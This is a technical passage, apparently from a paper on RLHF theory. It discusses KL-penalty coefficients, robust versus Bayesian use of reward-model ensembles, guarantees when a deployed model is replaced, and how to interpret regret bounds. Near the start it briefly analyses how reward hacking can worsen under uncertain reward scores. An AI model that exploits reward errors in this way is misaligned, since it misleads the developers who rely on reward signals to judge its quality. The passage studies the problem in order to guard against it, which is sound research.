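Suppose two reward models disagree about one response, scoring it 0 and 1, and both score another response 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the Bayesian formula assigns the disputed response a value of 0.93, and the robust formula assigns it 0.07. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the Bayesian policy produces the disputed one 74 times as often as the other, while the robust policy favors the other by the same factor. Treating the policy as a posterior therefore does not protect against reward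 hacking, and can make it worse when the scores are uncertain.

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the policy penalty and the adversary, but remark that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide." This distinction affects whether $\beta$ should fall as data grow. It should if the KL penalty is the only protection against reward errors that shrink with data. The bounds of Nika and colleagues for DPO and of Huang and colleagues for $\chi$PO suggest a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, while the budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend implies a much slower decline.

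If $\beta$ is instead chosen to keep a certain amount of the reference policy's variety, more comparisons are no reason to change it. A separate uncertainty term shrinks automatically as the data reduce uncertainty. For example, if more data bring the two scores for the disputed response to 0.45 and 0.55, the robust deduction falls from 0.43 to 0.012 with $\beta$ still at 0.1.

This works only if disagreement among reward models reflects their real uncertainty. Models that learn the same labeling mistake will agree. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. With five models, Hahami and colleagues put the relative error in the variance estimate at about 71%.

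### Promising not to get worse

A company that replaces a deployed model may care less about how close the new model is to optimal than about whether it is worse for users than the old one. A KL budget is practical because developers can check it from samples without knowing $r^*$. But it limits only the distance from the reference model, so a new model within the budget can still be worse than the one it replaces.

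A guarantee that the new model's true reward is no lower than the old model's addresses quality directly. But returning the old model unchanged would satisfy it, so developers need another measure to judge progress. An average improvement can also hide losses on some prompts. If a model's reward rises by 0.2 on 90% of prompts and falls by 0.5 on the rest, its average reward rises by 0.13, even though one prompt in ten gets a much worse answer.

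### Matching the target to the purpose

| Purpose | Target | What to report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that an algorithm learns efficiently | Regularized gap at a fixed $\beta$ | The reference policy's own gap |
| Compare runs with different $\beta$ | True reward on the same prompts | Each run's KL divergence |
| Certify a replacement for a deployed model | True reward relative to the old model | Results by type of prompt, and rare failures |

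A proof of efficiency can use the KL-regularized objective with $\beta$ fixed. This removes the regularization bias, which more data cannot reduce, so the remaining error depends on how well the algorithm learns. Evaluations at a single $\beta$ can use the same objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* notes that reward minus KL penalty condenses into one number the trade-off curve between reward and divergence that researchers often plot.

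The regularized value is misleading when comparing runs that use different values of $\beta$. Suppose one run at $\beta=0.1$ ends with a true reward of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, and another at $\beta=0.02$ ends with a true reward of 0.7 and a divergence of 6. Their regularized values are 0.40 and 0.58. The second run scores higher, although it has less reward and has moved farther from the reference policy. If both runs were scored with the same $\beta$, the first would score higher, whatever the value of $\beta$.

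A developer can certify a new model by asking people to compare its answers with the old model's. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,600 independent comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't need a coverage coefficient because the developer can sample from both models.

Such a test can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of not appearing among 4,600. A win rate above half also doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. If the new model's reward is 1 point higher on 90% of prompts and 12 points lower on the others, the model wins 66% of Bradley–Terry comparisons, but its average reward is 0.3 points lower.

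### Four questions to ask of a theorem

1. Whose reward does the gap use, and does it subtract a KL penalty?
2. Which comparator does the learned policy have to match?
3. What is $\beta$? It may be fixed, shrink with the data, or depend on quantities that nobody knows.
4. What is the coverage constant, and does it concern only the comparator or every policy?

The first question includes who did the labeling. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects, and warn that such disagreement makes a single true reward problematic. These rates alone don't rule out a single true reward, because under the Bradley–Terry model labelers who share one still sometimes pick the worse response. If each independently picks the better response 83% of the time, two of them agree about 72% of the time.

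Theorem 1 of Xiong and colleagues, for learning from a fixed dataset, shows how the questions work. Their algorithm maximizes the training objective minus a further penalty for uncertainty. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses, $\nu$ a baseline vector that the developer chooses, and $w$ the weight on uncertainty. With high probability,

$$J_\beta(\pi^c)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le 2w\,\big\Vert\bar\phi(\pi^c)-\nu\big\Vert_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

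The matrix $\Sigma$ adds up the feature differences in the data, so the norm is large in directions where the compared responses seldom differed.

The gap is measured in $r^*$ minus the KL penalty, and $r^*$ must be linear in known features. The comparator can be any policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi/\beta}$ with weights $\theta$ of bounded norm. This class includes $\pi^*_\beta$ and the reference policy, but generally not a policy that always gives the best response. The KL coefficient is fixed and doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound shrinks at the slow rate.

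The norm is the coverage constant, and it measures coverage of the comparator only. Consider an example with 100 features, a weight limit of 1, a 5% chance of failure, and 100,000 comparisons whose feature differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. If the comparator's average features are 0.5 away from the baseline, the bound is about 1.6, ignoring constant factors, which exceeds the range of the reward. With ten million comparisons, the bound falls to 0.16.

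The same theorem gives a much stronger result for a deployed model. If the developer uses the old model's average features as $\nu$ and the old model as the comparator, the right side is zero, so the new policy scores at least as high as the old one under $J_\beta$, no matter how poor the coverage is.

For the theorem to guarantee that the new model's true reward is no lower than the old model's, the old model should also be the reference policy. Otherwise, a smaller KL penalty can offset a loss in true reward. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the KL divergence from the reference is 5 for the old model and 3 for the new one. The new model's penalty is 0.2 lower, so it could lose 0.2 in true reward and still satisfy the theorem.

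The guarantee is also hard to use. The uncertainty penalty depends on the policy's average features, so a developer cannot simply subtract it from each response's reward and run PPO. Xiong and colleagues offer a second version that allows this, but its bound averages the norm over individual responses. That average is generally positive even for the old model, so this version no longer guarantees that the new model is at least as good.
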